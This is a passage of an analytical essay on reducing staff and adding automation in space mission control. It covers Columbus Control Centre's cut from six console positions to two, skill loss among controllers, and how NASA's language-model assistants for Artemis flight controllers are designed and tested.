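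NASA did not consider this information critical to the safety of the crew or the station, so it had let the planners' tools develop separately from the flight software and borrow freely from ordinary office products. That judgment seems right for most of the messages, since a late photograph or a missing news file wouldn't hurt anyone. But the messages also included new procedures for the crew, and a procedure with a missing step could be dangerous if nobody noticed. Treating the messages as non-critical therefore made sense only as long as people read them with some care.

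Parts of the method would suit critical tasks. Engineers who watch the work before automating it are more likely to find the exceptions. Running the software first on a machine that people can disconnect limits the damage from an early mistake. NASA took a similar approach with the shuttle's vibration monitor, which flew for years without being able to shut down an engine.

The evidence is much harder to transfer to fault monitoring, because OCAMS did a task that came up all the time. It received 9,900 files a week, more than three times the 2,995 flawless trials needed to show a reliability of 99.9%. It would have failed that test badly in 2008, but its developers had enough cases to find that out. A monitor looking for two real faults a year would need many centuries to encounter as many cases.

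Mistakes were also easy to undo. When the agents failed, the standard remedy was to restart them and run the same batch of files again, but a launch can't be rerun after a false engine shutdown. The tool was also well worth having even though it needed help with 14% of its files, while few controllers would stop watching a pump because software caught 86% of its faults.

People still had to handle what did not fit the rules. Clancey and colleagues give the example of an astronaut whose mail file has grown too large, where someone has to decide how to raise the matter tactfully. They also cite the far more serious case of Columbia's last flight in 2003, when people interpreted a computer model as showing that foam could not have damaged the shuttle, and concluded that they did not need photographs of the possible damage. Someone needed to ask whether the model applied at all. In the published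 version of their paper, *Workflow agents versus expert systems* (2009), they say their research had turned to this problem, and to software that would help people see when its own models are inadequate.

OCAMS had a simpler safeguard because the officers had insisted on always being able to go back to mirroring by hand. This also let trainees learn the job without the software. But a manual backup depends on people who have practised the work, and the project aimed to eliminate that job.

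## The Columbus Control Centre's reduction from six positions to two

NASA wrote software to do the planners' support work in Houston before it stopped staffing their consoles. The Columbus Control Centre, a smaller centre near Munich, removed a larger share of its positions, mainly to save money. It runs Columbus, the European laboratory that the shuttle Atlantis carried to the station in February 2008. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) operates the centre for ESA, and the centre's flight director reports to the station's flight director in Houston.

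### Why one position needs six people

DLR planned the Columbus team from its experience of short shuttle missions. Sabath, Kuch and colleagues (2014), in *The Future of Columbus Operations*, list six flight control positions that the centre meant to staff at all hours:

- the flight director
- a systems engineer
- a data management expert, for the module's computers and networks
- a communications expert
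- an operations communicator, who coordinated the experiments
- a planner, who looked after the timeline

Two more controllers worked office hours, one responsible for stowage and maintenance and the other for talking to the crew. A separate ground control team staffed two positions around the clock to keep the centre's computers and data links running.

Sabath and colleagues also give a rule for staffing. Covering one 24/7 position for a year or more takes at least six people, plus others to do office work and replace those who leave. Assuming eight-hour shifts and a five-day week, the position has 1,095 shifts a year and each person has 260 working days, or perhaps 210 after holidays and illness. The shifts alone therefore require about 5.2 people (1,095 ÷ 210). With six people, each works about 183 shifts and has 27 days left for training and preparation. If one of them resigns, the other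 five must each work 219 shifts, more than the 210 days they have. A replacement needs about a year of special training before working on console, according to DLR's *Columbus* (2023).

By this rule, six positions need at least 36 people and two need at least 12.

### How the centre removed four positions

| From | Flight control positions staffed at all hours | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Original plan | Flight director; systems; data management; communications; operations communicator; planner | |
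| 2008 | Flight director; systems; data management and communications; operations communicator and planner | Two mergers |
| April 2013 | Flight director; STRATOS; operations communicator and planner | One merger |
| January 2014 | Flight director; STRATOS | Planning moved to a day shift, and most work on experiments moved to other centres |

ESA introduced the four-position plan in December 2006, before Columbus had flown, and the centre adopted it as soon as the installation mission ended. Launch delays had made it hard to know when the full team would be needed, so the centre had too few controllers when Columbus flew. Merging positions eased the shortage, but the certified controllers then had to qualify for the combined jobs while new ones were still learning. The groups did not all have their full number of certified people until 2010.

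The next merger created the STRATOS position (Safeguarding, Thermal, Resources, Avionics, Telecommunications, Operations, Systems). One controller now looked after the module's power, cooling, life support, computers and communications. Sabath, Söllner and Schulze-Varnholt (2012), in *Development and Implementation of a new Columbus Operations Setup*, warned beforehand that this controller would no longer be able to do many tasks in parallel, and that a second STRATOS specialist would have to help with special jobs such as replacing equipment.

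The last cut began in August 2013, while controllers were still training for STRATOS, and took less than six months. It grew out of a plan called "night watch", which assumed that most experiments would run during the day on weekdays and that a small emergency team could cover the rest. A new daytime position, COMET, took over the planning. The European centres that support particular experiments became responsible for them, and the flight director handled the remaining coordination. ESA and its partners let controllers work from temporary notes because there was no time to update the manuals first.

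DLR's *Human Spaceflight Operations* (2025) lists the same two flight control positions at all hours, plus one ground controller. The centre had planned to staff COMET seven days a week, but by 2025 it did so only on weekdays.

### Budget, mergers and automation

Sabath and colleagues wrote in 2012 that STRATOS was partly a response to the team's growing efficiency, but that its main purpose was to keep Columbus affordable until at least 2020. In *New Col-CC Operations Concept and New Challenges*, Baklanenko, Sabath and Söllner (2014) wrote that the team had looked for ways to work more efficiently but had not found enough to offset the cut in staff, so its performance would have to fall. They described the reduction in resources as "much larger than the gained efficiency increase".

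None of these papers attributes the removal of a position to automation. Three of the four positions disappeared through mergers, and the fourth was removed because its work moved to the daytime or to other people.

Columbus's most critical computers monitor the module and act by themselves when certain equipment fails. In July 2012 a data storage unit broke down and a second unit took over automatically, as had happened several times since 2008. Engineers and controllers still spent the next 18 days finding and testing a way to restart the broken unit from its spare drive, which spared the crew a repair of up to three hours. This automation makes it safer to have only a few people on duty, because nobody has to react within seconds. But it was already working when the centre had four positions, so it cannot explain why two were enough later.

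The number of consoles also exaggerates the saving. The experiment centres took on extra work, which does not appear in a count of positions near Munich. STRATOS also needed far more than six people. The centre planned to retrain 14 controllers from the two old groups, and when Hartmann, Patsch and colleagues studied the position in *Columbus Ground Systems* (2025), its team had 14 certified members and two trainees. The controllers also write procedures, prepare commands and maintain displays, and merging two consoles does not reduce that work.

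When Houston merged its six core station positions into four in 2010, NASA's flight directors attributed the change to the station's maturity. Columbus had also matured, but the people running it did not think this justified cutting six positions to two.

### What the team lost, and how it defended the result

According to Sabath and colleagues, the reduction meant that controllers had to activate experiments one after another and planners had to leave gaps in the schedule for delays. Replanning was possible during one shift a day instead of three. The people on console had less detailed technical knowledge and could not respond as flexibly to sudden changes, including anomalies.

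The team also lost what Germans call the four-eyes principle, under which a second qualified person checks a decision. With only one technical position, nobody else on shift could do this for technical decisions. To take invented figures, if a controller makes a wrong decision once in 200 cases and a second controller would notice three-quarters of these mistakes, the second controller reduces the error rate to one in 800. The real benefit may be smaller, since both controllers can be misled by the same display. The flight director can still ask questions, but usually has less technical knowledge of the equipment.

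Sabath and colleagues argued that careful planning would keep the workload manageable most of the time and that extra people could help during busy periods. They did not claim that the new arrangement was as good as the old one. They argued that two positions were the minimum because one person could not combine technical knowledge, commanding and emergency response with responsibility for safety and for coordinating with every partner. NASA also expected the centre to take full responsibility for its module.

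They worked for the organisation that was losing staff, so they had a reason to stress the danger of further cuts. But they were also admitting to ESA, their customer, that the service had worsened, which makes the list of losses more believable.

### The years after 2014

In the first half of 2014, the team was constantly close to its limits, and partly overloaded whenever several activities coincided. Leuoth, Sabath and Söllner (2015), in *Consolidating Columbus Operations and Looking for New Frontiers*, report that finding workarounds and reducing the workload took all of 2014 and part of 2015, and that busy periods still stretched the controllers to the limit.

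*Adapting Columbus Operations and Providing a Basis for Future Endeavours* (Bach, Sabath and colleagues, 2016) describes the two-position arrangement as fully in place after three long missions by ESA astronauts, and says that a new division of responsibilities, which ESA introduced in July 2015, had made operations more efficient. In July 2016 a water separator in Columbus shut down, and the team switched to the second unit.

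A harder job came in 2023, when the centre modernised the module's data management system and had to turn several onboard systems off and on again in coordination with the crew. ESA's *Columbus at 100 000 orbits* (2025) reports 19,280 shifts between the launch and September 2025. The centre was still working around the clock in 2026, according to ESA's *Mission Control Keeping Columbus Running 24 7* (2026).

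This record shows that two flight controllers can run the laboratory for more than a decade. It does not show whether Sabath and colleagues were right about the increased risk of errors, since neither they nor Bach and colleagues give error rates from before and after the cuts. A higher rate of small mistakes could easily go unnoticed when missions succeed.

The best evidence on the controllers' work comes from Hartmann and colleagues, who interviewed 12 of the 14 certified STRATOS controllers and one former controller. The controllers described most commanding mistakes as minor and rare, and blamed them on overload, distraction, time pressure and inattention. Their most common errors included skipping steps and sending commands while the signal was lost.

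The STRATOS console has 13 screens and can display about 26,000 measurements. The monitoring software checks measurements against limits and gives a yellow alert for a small deviation and a red alert for a large one. It does not take the day's schedule into account, so opening a valve as planned can set off an alert just as a fault would. The controller then has to adjust the limits by hand. False alerts were frequent, and controllers sometimes missed a reading outside its limits because the screens were too far apart. When many alerts arrived together, controllers had to scroll through the list to see them all.

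Interruptions were also frequent, and most of the controllers found it hard to return to what they had been doing. Bach and colleagues describe a procedure for starting up a rack of experiments in which the power comes on a few steps before the smoke detectors. If an interruption makes the controller stop between these steps, a small fire in the rack could go undetected. A second technical controller could have answered the interrupting call or noticed that the procedure had stopped halfway.

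### How controllers lose practice

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why an operator who mostly watches a machine may be badly prepared to take over from it. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to people, including the handling of failures that nobody knew how to automate. People recall knowledge quickly only if they use it often, and they learn to handle a complicated system by acting on it and seeing the results. An operator who rarely does either gets slower and less sure. People are also poor at watching for rare events, and their attention fades after about half an hour if almost nothing happens.

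Bainbridge noted that the first people to supervise an automated plant usually do it well, because they used to run it by hand. Their successors never had that practice. A company can therefore remove the manual work, see no decline for years, and notice the loss of skill only after the experienced operators retire.

Columbus fits this argument only partly, because STRATOS controllers do more than wait for a machine to fail. They still send commands every day, and they deal with small anomalies as part of the job. In ESA's *Station, this is Munich*, flight director Michael Demel gives the example of a new piece of hardware that tripped its power outlet. The team had to work out why while the crew checked for smoke or an unusual smell.

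Merging jobs can reduce practice even without automation. Suppose Columbus has 12 difficult faults a year, four each in systems, data management and communications. In the original plan, six specialists in each field would share its four faults, so each would handle one about every 18 months. If 14 STRATOS controllers share all 12, each handles one about every 14 months and gets slightly more practice at troubleshooting in general. But each handles a fault in any given field only every three and a half years, and so gets much less practice at that kind of problem.

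Many controllers would leave before seeing two such faults in the same field. The most experienced controller interviewed had been in the job for seven years and the newest for a few weeks, and all were between 26 and 35. DLR attributes the constant turnover to shift work and heavy responsibility, and says many former controllers moved on to important jobs elsewhere in the space industry. By 2023, only a few of the team had worked on the mission that installed Columbus, so most had learned from successors of the people who first switched it on.

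### Cross-certification and simulation

The centre's main remedy was to teach each specialist the other half of the job. At first, only certified controllers took this training. They could skip the basics, but the plan still allowed about seven months for each. At least two would be in training at any time, which left fewer people for the consoles. Sabath and colleagues estimated that the whole transition would take more than three years, partly because the centre could run only a limited number of simulations.

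The new position, STRATOS, was also tested in simulations before anyone relied on it. *First Experience with New Col-CC Console Setup* (Sabath, Söllner and Schulze-Varnholt, 2013) reports that the first simulations showed it was workable but needed some adjustment. During the changeover, the centre kept some double shifts with the old specialists, and dropped most of these shifts once more than half the team had qualified.

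Sabath and colleagues found that they had to cut the knowledge of Columbus required for cross-certification to the minimum, because more would have overloaded controllers in training and on console. Of the 13 controllers interviewed later, seven specialised in data and communications and six in power, cooling and life support. If faults are split evenly between these two areas, about half will reach a controller who specialises in the other one. That controller may be able to phone a specialist, but must first recognise the need for help.

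New recruits study the theory, work shifts alongside experienced controllers, and take part in European and NASA simulations, as a trainee explains in SSC's *Managing the onboard system on the ISS* (2026). DLR has a full simulator for the whole team and a desktop version for smaller exercises. Instructors can insert failures so that controllers practise faults they might otherwise meet once in several years.

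Bainbridge noted that simulator training cannot cover faults nobody has thought of, so operators should learn general ways of investigating a problem as well as the right response to each known fault. She also concluded that the most reliable automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice from real events.

Budget cuts make simulation training harder to provide. The ground control team had helped to run the simulations, and in 2014 Sabath and colleagues had no solution for losing most of that help when the ground team shrank too. STRATOS controllers told Hartmann and colleagues that they had so few days away from the console that they sometimes did office work during shifts. Managers who remove a position because faults are rare should probably keep some of the saving for simulations, because the rarity of faults is also a reason to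 practise handling them.

### New monitoring software by 2026

The centre has been replacing the software that receives telemetry and sends commands. *Transitioning from LEO to Lunar Missions* (Trebbin, Hermannsdörfer and colleagues, 2025) describes several improvements that controllers had asked for. The new system works out when the station is in contact, checks whether the expected telemetry is arriving, and lets controllers switch on many limits at once. It also automates much of the file transfer work, which should save about an hour a week, under 1% of the 168 hours a week that someone has to staff the console.

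The developers planned to have controllers test the new system on console during 2025. It is unclear whether the new system has fully replaced the old one. DLR's *The new Monitoring and Control System at work* calls the upgrade complete, while SSC's *Engineering the backbone of space missions* (November 2025) still describes the redevelopment as under way.

Learned monitors have not got as far. Between 2022 and 2024, Airbus built a demonstrator called ORBIT-STAR to detect faults in one Columbus subsystem. According to ESA's *Using AI for more reliable space missions*, it could also choose actions, within set guidelines, to prevent further damage. Controllers have to memorise a great deal of documentation, so DLR researchers have tried using language models to search old anomaly reports. *Enhancing Operations at Col-CC by Utilizing LLMs, KGs, and RAG* (Bensch, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025)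 found that ordinary text search combined with a language model was weak at producing exact lists, such as every report about one power unit. Searching a structured database of linked facts gave complete answers that people could trace to their sources, but it could not handle questions that connected more than two types of record.

The most ambitious project is METIS, an assistant meant eventually to help crews far from Earth. Separate programs would monitor the spacecraft, explain anomalies, revise procedures and prepare commands. Hartmann, Speth and colleagues (2024), in *METIS*, give the cost of round-the-clock operations as one of the motives, so such software might one day be used to justify a smaller team, though it has not been so far. A DLR announcement of July 2026, republished in Silicon Saxony's *DLR* (2026), describes METIS as a set of prototypes on the ground, which the developers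 had tested only with the Columbus simulator.

METIS is supposed to learn from the module's telemetry, procedures and anomaly reports, and from what flight controllers know about how a reading fits the situation. Its developers therefore depend on the same expertise that the mergers reduced on console. They hope to test it on the station once it is mature enough.

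## Language-model assistants for Artemis flight controllers

DLR's researchers tried using language models, programs that learn to produce text from huge amounts of existing text, to search old anomaly reports for the Columbus controllers. Controllers in Houston also need to search old documents, and they have many more of them. Around the time of Artemis II, in April 2026, NASA was working on three assistants based on language models. Two find and summarise information. The third, a prototype, would join a controller's team and talk over the headset.

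In NASA's plans for all three, people still make the decisions. Kevin Murphy, NASA's acting chief AI officer, said in an interview that the agency did not really have AI making decisions for it (NASA, 2026). He said NASA lets researchers experiment freely but asks for more rigorous tests when a use of AI could affect safety.

### MERAIDA

When Orion's flight software reports a fault, engineers in the Mission Evaluation Room may need to know which flight rule applies, whether the same fault occurred in testing, and how their colleagues dealt with it. The Mission Evaluation Room AI Digital Assistant, or MERAIDA, should find this information quickly. Wang and Delgado describe its design in *The Role of AI in JSC Engineering*. It takes in fault data from Orion and searches an index of flight rules, entries from the issue-tracking program Jira, and other records of past problems. Several language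 models divide the work of analysing the question, retrieving material and summarising it. The tool is designed to handle a limited range of questions and to show the engineer the source of each piece of information.

MERAIDA runs on local computers instead of a cloud service. This keeps sensitive data in the building, and the tool doesn't depend on an outside connection during a flight. Its model is probably weaker as a result, since the strongest models are mostly available only through their makers' own data centres.

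The project has four people assigned to testing and three Orion experts, but NASA has published no test results. Wang and Delgado list its use by flight controllers as still in preparation. It is unclear whether the engineers relied on it during Artemis II.

### Holy Grail

Before a crewed launch, NASA managers decide at flight readiness reviews whether the mission is "go" or "no go". Troy LeBlanc, chief information officer of Johnson Space Center, said in a May 2026 speech (ACT-IAC's *ICYMI ET&I Keynote Dr. Troy LeBlanc*) that the evidence for Artemis II was spread over at least ten data domains, each with its own format and owner. The evidence included hazard reports, risk analyses, abort procedures, launch criteria and waivers. In November 2025, his team built an AI agent called Holy Grail to help NASA's safety engineers search all of these domains.

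The engineers wanted to ask questions in plain language and get sourced answers within seconds. The tool also had to read both spreadsheets and documents, resolve discrepancies between them, and produce figures and tables. According to LeBlanc, questions that used to take weeks to answer now took minutes, and the engineers could have a briefing for senior managers ready straight away.

LeBlanc said that the agent prepares a "risk-based recommendation" on whether it is safe to fly but does not answer the go or no-go question. Recommending and deciding are hard to separate in practice, because a summary that leaves out a risk can influence the decision without recommending anything.

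A contractor's account, Chainguard's *Securing the next Moon Age*, describes what is evidently the same tool under another name. The team first tried splitting the files into passages and searching those, but large spreadsheets lost their structure. If a passage contains the row "H-12, open, 3" without its column headings, nobody can tell whether 3 is the severity of the hazard or the number of safeguards. The team then connected the language model to a database so that it could write queries, such as "count the open hazards of the highest severity", which an engineer can read and run again.

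This makes an answer traceable, but the query can still be wrong. If one supplier marks a finished hazard "closed" and another marks it "accepted", a query that looks only for "closed" would count all the second supplier's hazards as open. LeBlanc also said the agent worked out how the ten domains were related, which programmers would normally have mapped by hand. If it matched two part numbers that refer to different parts, every answer that used the match would be wrong in the same way.

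NASA has given no figures for how often Holy Grail's answers were right or how often it missed something important. The crew's safe return is very weak evidence of the tool's reliability, because NASA would have held the same reviews without it. LeBlanc reported heavy use of Luna, the platform on which Holy Grail runs, with about 19 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process) used in roughly six weeks. That figure covers every AI tool on the platform and measures usage rather than the quality of the answers.

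### An agent in the back room

NASA is also working with Microsoft on an agent for mission control. LeBlanc asked his audience to imagine a front-room controller with three people and an AI agent in a back room, each looking after part of a larger system. The controller would talk to the agent over the headset as they would to a colleague. The agent might also speak up unprompted, for example to report that a temperature had passed a limit.

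LeBlanc said that this was not about replacing the flight controller. That may be true of the controller in the front room, but in his example the agent has replaced someone in the back room. If that position were staffed 24/7, the agent would reduce the staff by at least six people, according to the rule that the Columbus planners used.

| Tool | Who uses it | Stage reached | Published test results |
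|---|---|---|---|
| MERAIDA | Orion flight software engineers | In development, with control-room use in preparation | None |
| Holy Grail | Safety engineers | In use before Artemis II | None |
| Back-room agent | Front-room flight controllers | Prototype in May 2026 | None |

These tools are also hard to find in NASA's public records. FedScoop's *From space photography to mission readiness, NASA turns to AI* reports that the agency's inventory of AI uses, updated in May 2026, had over 400 entries, most of them pilots or not yet deployed. None contained the words "Holy Grail" or "Luna". LeBlanc told FedScoop that Holy Grail runs on Google's models but that NASA developed the system itself.

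After an executive order of 29 September 2026, NASA began updating its communications, and some pages now say "super intelligence" where they used to say "artificial intelligence". *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024) is one of these pages, and NASA first published it more than two years before the order. A search for news of these tools therefore needs both terms, and the new term doesn't mean that a tool has become more capable.

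### How retrieval works

A language model that answers from memory may have learned nothing about Orion's flight rules, or may have learned an old version. Most assistants of this kind therefore look up the relevant text first, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Belo, Guimarães and Soares (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Retrieval-Augmented Generation and Language Models for Space Operations*, and Baron, Marche and colleagues (2025), in *AI4U, Digital Assistant for Operations*, describe much the same steps:

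1. Staff choose the approved documents, and a program cuts them into passages of a few hundred words.
2. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings should get similar vectors.
3. When someone asks a question, the same model turns the question into a vector.
4. The program finds the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's. Some systems then use a reranker, a slower model that reads the question and each passage together and puts the best passages first.
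5. The program gives these passages to the language model along with the question.
6. The language model writes an answer, ideally with a link to each passage it used.

The usual measure of closeness in step 4 is cosine similarity. For a question vector **q** and a passage vector **p**:

similarity = (**q** · **p**) ÷ (|**q**| × |**p**|)

In a simplified example with two-number vectors, a question is represented by (0.6, 0.8) and a passage about coolant pumps by (0.8, 0.6). Both vectors have a length of 1, and their similarity is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. A passage about crew meals at (1, 0) has a similarity to the question of only 0.6, so the program ranks the passage about pumps higher. Real vectors often have around a thousand numbers.

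Belo and colleagues compared eight embedding models with BM25, an older method that scores passages by the words they share with the question. BM25 was among the most consistent, partly because the researchers had used it to choose the 100 candidate passages from which they built their answer key. But the result is plausible for mission control, where a question often contains an exact part number or error code, and a passage about a similar part is no use.

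### What retrieval prevents and what it leaves

The same researchers tested how much the right passage helps. They gave a small language model, Llama 3 8B, 60 questions about European space missions, each with the correct passage mixed in with four random ones. It answered 56 correctly, compared with three when it had no passages.

This is strong evidence that retrieval can supply facts a model doesn't know, but weaker evidence about how a complete assistant would perform, because the researchers had already done the retrieval. If a real system found the right passage 90% of the time, and the model were 93% accurate with it and 5% accurate without it, overall accuracy would be 0.9 × 0.93 + 0.1 × 0.05, or about 84%. The random passages were also fairly easy to ignore. A superseded version of the same flight rule would be much harder to ignore, since it would look as relevant as the current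 one.

One of the four mistakes was on a question about the size of the solar array on ATHENA, a planned X-ray telescope. The passage gave the area as 30 square metres but did not mention ATHENA by name, so the model replied that the information wasn't there. It failed in a similar way on two other questions. On the fourth, it had to name the organisations supporting a study but named the ones that had requested and paid for it.

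The first three mistakes are fairly safe, because an engineer who gets no answer knows to keep looking. The fourth is dangerous because both sets of organisations were in the passage, so the answer would have come with a genuine source that appeared to support it.

Names go missing partly because documents are cut into passages. In a separate test on documents about space debris, Belo and colleagues found that passages of 512 tokens worked better than passages of 2,000. When they also used a reranker, the share of the top three passages that another language model rated highly relevant rose from 40% to 48%. But a shorter passage is more likely to lose the heading that names the spacecraft. Developers can attach the spacecraft's name and the document's version and date to every passage, which would also help the program leave out superseded rules.

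Even when retrieval works well, it is a bad fit for some questions. It returns only the few best passages, so it may miss items when someone asks for every report on a power unit. Bensch and colleagues found this weakness at Columbus. Retrieval also cannot find the cause of a fault that nobody has written about. It will still return the most similar old fault as the best match, and the model may use that fault to explain the new one.

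### Why a fluent wrong answer differs from a false alarm

A false alarm is wrong about something narrow, such as whether a pressure is too low. The controller knows that alarms need checking and can usually compare the reading with others. A wrong answer from a language model looks like a right one, and the person reading it asked because they didn't know the answer. It can also do the same harm as a missed detection, because an engineer who reads that a fault is known and harmless may stop investigating.

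Users will have trouble learning how often an assistant is wrong. If it is right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, there is a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that a new user's first 20 answers will all be correct. That user may reasonably conclude that checking the answers is a waste of time.

More errors can get through with a more accurate assistant if people check its answers less often. Suppose an assistant is wrong 10% of the time, and people check 90% of its answers and catch every error in those. Errors then get through in 1% of all answers. If a better version is wrong only 2% of the time but people check just 20% of its answers, errors get through in 1.6%.

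Language models' wrong answers can sound convincing, as a test in air traffic control shows. In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026) had nine models play the controller for a small aircraft flying around San Francisco Bay. They took the pilot's words from a transcript of a real flight with 36 exchanges, varied the models' prompts, and compared the models' replies with the real controllers' replies over 540 complete conversations. The models reliably sounded like controllers, but the content of their instructions was much less reliable.

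Earlier errors also led to later ones. In one exchange, a model that had repeatedly acknowledged the pilot answered only "Roger" when it should have ended radar service and handed the aircraft over to the next control tower. When the researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with the real controller's, it gave the right instruction and radio frequency. Detailed rules did not prevent such errors. The longest and strictest set of instructions produced the worst results, except when the model had the correct history.

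The test used one flight, and the pilot's lines stayed the same whatever the model said, so a bad instruction could not affect the aircraft's course. The models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both surpassed by newer models by late 2026, and some much smaller models. The exact error rates will have dated quickly, but the effect of the conversation's history is worth designing for. If the back-room agent has to follow a problem for hours, it should work from the official log and current telemetry instead of its own earlier remarks. The onboard triage system built around the ammonia alarm has a similar safeguard, since its language model cannot alter the incident record.

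### How air traffic controllers decide what to trust

Air traffic controllers already depend on imperfect software. For *Trustworthy AI*, Procter and Rouncefield (2025) observed controllers in two British control rooms and interviewed 12 of them at length. One of the controllers' tools predicts which aircraft will come too close to each other. A controller recalled that at least half of the conflicts one tool displayed were never real, so the skill lay in filtering those out. Another said that about 90% of what a tool did was "spot on", but that its errors had caught them off guard in certain situations, so they now watched it more closely there.

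Procter and Rouncefield call this knowledge the "trust contours" of a tool, meaning a sense of where it is and isn't dependable. They conclude that imperfect AI tools could be useful in air traffic control, provided that controllers can recognise those boundaries. This is Lee and See's calibrated trust, but controllers develop it on the job and share it by swapping tips about the tools. Different teams also use the tools in different ways.

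In a later paper, *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, Procter and Rouncefield (2026) describe how this fits with trust in people and institutions. Air traffic controllers leave more unsaid with experienced colleagues whose style they know, and take shortcuts that save time and fuel. With someone new, they are more formal and make their intentions explicit. They can work with a stranger because they trust that person's training and certification. To decide how far to trust a tool, they draw on what they know of the awkward cases and of how the tool works, and compare it with other tools. They are trained never to base a decision on a tool alone.

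The back-room agent would fill a human specialist's role and speak like a colleague, which might encourage controllers to treat it like one. But a human specialist in that role has been through years of training and simulations, and NASA has no equivalent certification for a language model. A person who is unsure may also hesitate or sound doubtful, while a synthetic voice can state a guess in the same tone as a flight rule.

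Flight controllers may also find it harder to learn when a language model is reliable. British air traffic controllers use their tools every working day, while Artemis II lasted ten days and flights to the Moon are rare. The conflict detector also tends to be wrong in situations that controllers can recognise, whereas a language model may answer a question correctly and then fail when the same question is worded slightly differently. A new version of the model may have different weaknesses. Simulations could provide some of the missing practice, but only if they use the same version that people will use in flight.

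Procter and Rouncefield also warn that controllers could lose skills if they end up only supervising an agent. British air traffic controllers must spend at least 14 hours a month controlling traffic to stay certified. NASA could set a similar minimum for diagnosing faults without the assistant, mostly in simulations.

### Testing an assistant in stages

Engineers have a practical problem in proving any of this. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, call it a "trust gap": nobody trusts a new system enough to give it the test opportunities that could earn their trust. They propose to work up to a flight through increasingly realistic tests:

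1. Run thousands of cheap simulations, looking for unusual cases in which the software fails.
2. Repeat the important ones in a more detailed simulation of the spacecraft.
3. Run the software on the real flight processor, connected to the simulation.
4. Add real equipment, such as the wheels that turn the spacecraft.
5. Where cameras or other sensors matter, use robots to imitate the spacecraft's motion.
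6. Test it in orbit.

People who will use the system should take part in tests during its development. In flight, a separate "watchdog" program estimates whether the software is likely to perform badly, and "guardrails" block or change unsafe commands.

Hobbs and colleagues insist on closed-loop tests, in which the software's decisions change what happens next. Replaying recorded data shows that the software runs, but bad decisions have no consequences in such a test. Their example was a neural network that pointed a small satellite at a target while keeping its sensor at least 45 degrees from the Sun. They ran thousands of simulations, ten tests with the flight processor and eight with the control hardware. The processor tests revealed a calculation error and showed that the network was sending commands too often for the satellite to settle. In orbit, the satellite behaved much as the ground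 tests had predicted. The watchdog's estimate began to fall about six minutes before the satellite stopped meeting its pointing requirement because it had to keep its sensor away from the Sun.

The eight hardware tests are more useful for finding mistakes than for measuring reliability. Even eight perfect results would show only that the failure rate was probably below about 31%. The watchdog result is a single success, without a reported false-alarm rate, and Hobbs and colleagues leave their guardrail results to later work.

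A pointing controller is very different from a language model, since anyone can measure the angle to the Sun but it takes an expert to judge an explanation of a software fault. The principle of working up in stages still applies. For MERAIDA or the back-room agent, the stages might look like this:

1. Ask questions with known answers, including some that the documents cannot answer and some for which an old rule conflicts with a new one.
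2. Replay past anomalies, giving the assistant only the documents and telemetry that existed at the time. Otherwise it may simply find the report that solved the problem.
3. Run full simulations with control teams, some with the assistant and some without, and let its advice affect what the team does.
4. Use it in shadow operation during a real flight, with experts grading its answers afterwards.
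5. Let controllers use it for advice, while a sample of its answers continues to go to experts.

The first stage is feasible. By the calculation used earlier for flight termination, 299 correct answers in a row would give 95% confidence that the assistant is at least 99% accurate on questions of the same kind. If an expert needs ten minutes to grade each answer, grading them all would take about 50 hours. As with a retrained monitor, NASA would have to start the count again whenever the model or its documents changed. A company may update a cloud model more often than NASA can repeat the tests, but a local tool like MERAIDA stays the same until NASA changes it.

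An ordinary program could serve as a watchdog by checking whether each cited passage exists, belongs to the current version and contains the numbers in the answer. It would not detect a wrong interpretation of the passage. The simplest guardrail is to give the assistant no way to send commands. NASA's software rules would still matter if a project relied on the assistant's advice to control a hazard.

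### Measuring the response to abnormal telemetry

NASA plans to begin with a narrower test of the back-room agent, which according to LeBlanc would show whether the agent makes flight controllers respond faster to abnormal telemetry. Response time is a sensible measure because it depends on the person and the software together, but an average can hide infrequent long delays. Suppose the agent saves 40 seconds in 95% of cases and misdirects the controller for 15 minutes in the other 5%. The average response is then about seven seconds slower, and a short test could easily include none of the bad cases. NASA should therefore record wrong actions and unnecessary interruptions as well as time.

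What NASA compares the agent with also matters. LeBlanc's example was a temperature above its limit, which an ordinary limit check already detects without a language model. If a spoken alert helps the controller notice sooner, a recorded message might work as well. Showing that the agent is useful would require harder cases, such as several alarms with one cause or a failed sensor that looks like a leak. The tests should also include some harmless anomalies.

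Speech also has drawbacks. It adds another voice to a busy headset, and controllers can't reread a spoken sentence or click on its source, so the agent should at least display the measurement and the flight rule it is talking about.

Baron and colleagues developed an assistant at the French space agency CNES for the crews of future Moon and Mars bases. It first tries to match each request to a list of simple ones, such as reading a carbon dioxide sensor. Conventional software handles those, usually in under a fifth of a second. Only requests that the assistant cannot match with confidence go to the language model. In mission control, a limit check could likewise raise the alarm while the language model looked for the relevant rule and past cases.

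### How widely to use them

The case for using these assistants widely rests on how much material people now have to get through. An engineer with a week to prepare for a review can follow up only so many questions. If each question takes only minutes to answer, the engineer can pursue a vague worry that would otherwise not be worth the time, and may find a risk buried in somebody else's spreadsheet. Someone who checks the source before acting on an answer loses little when the answer is wrong. LeBlanc argues that the benefits outweigh the risks, but he also wants NASA to train its staff to be sceptical of AI, and warns that reliability "does not automatically equal trustworthiness".

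Tremper (2026) argues in the Science News article *AI is not ready to fly solo in space* that AI, unlike the computers of science fiction, is not yet intelligent enough to handle the unknown and keep travellers safe. That judgement about intelligence looks less secure by the end of 2026, when the strongest models can prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades and complete long software projects with little help. But a mathematician can check a proof line by line before relying on it, whereas a controller with a failing pump may have two minutes, incomplete data and no way to check the diagnosis before acting on it.

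None of NASA's three assistants would work alone, so Tremper's objection doesn't rule them out. The objection is stronger against the back-room agent than against Holy Grail, whose users had months before launch to check the summary against its sources. Until NASA has results from simulations, the agent would be better as an addition to a fully staffed back room, where the staff could catch its mistakes and NASA could count them.
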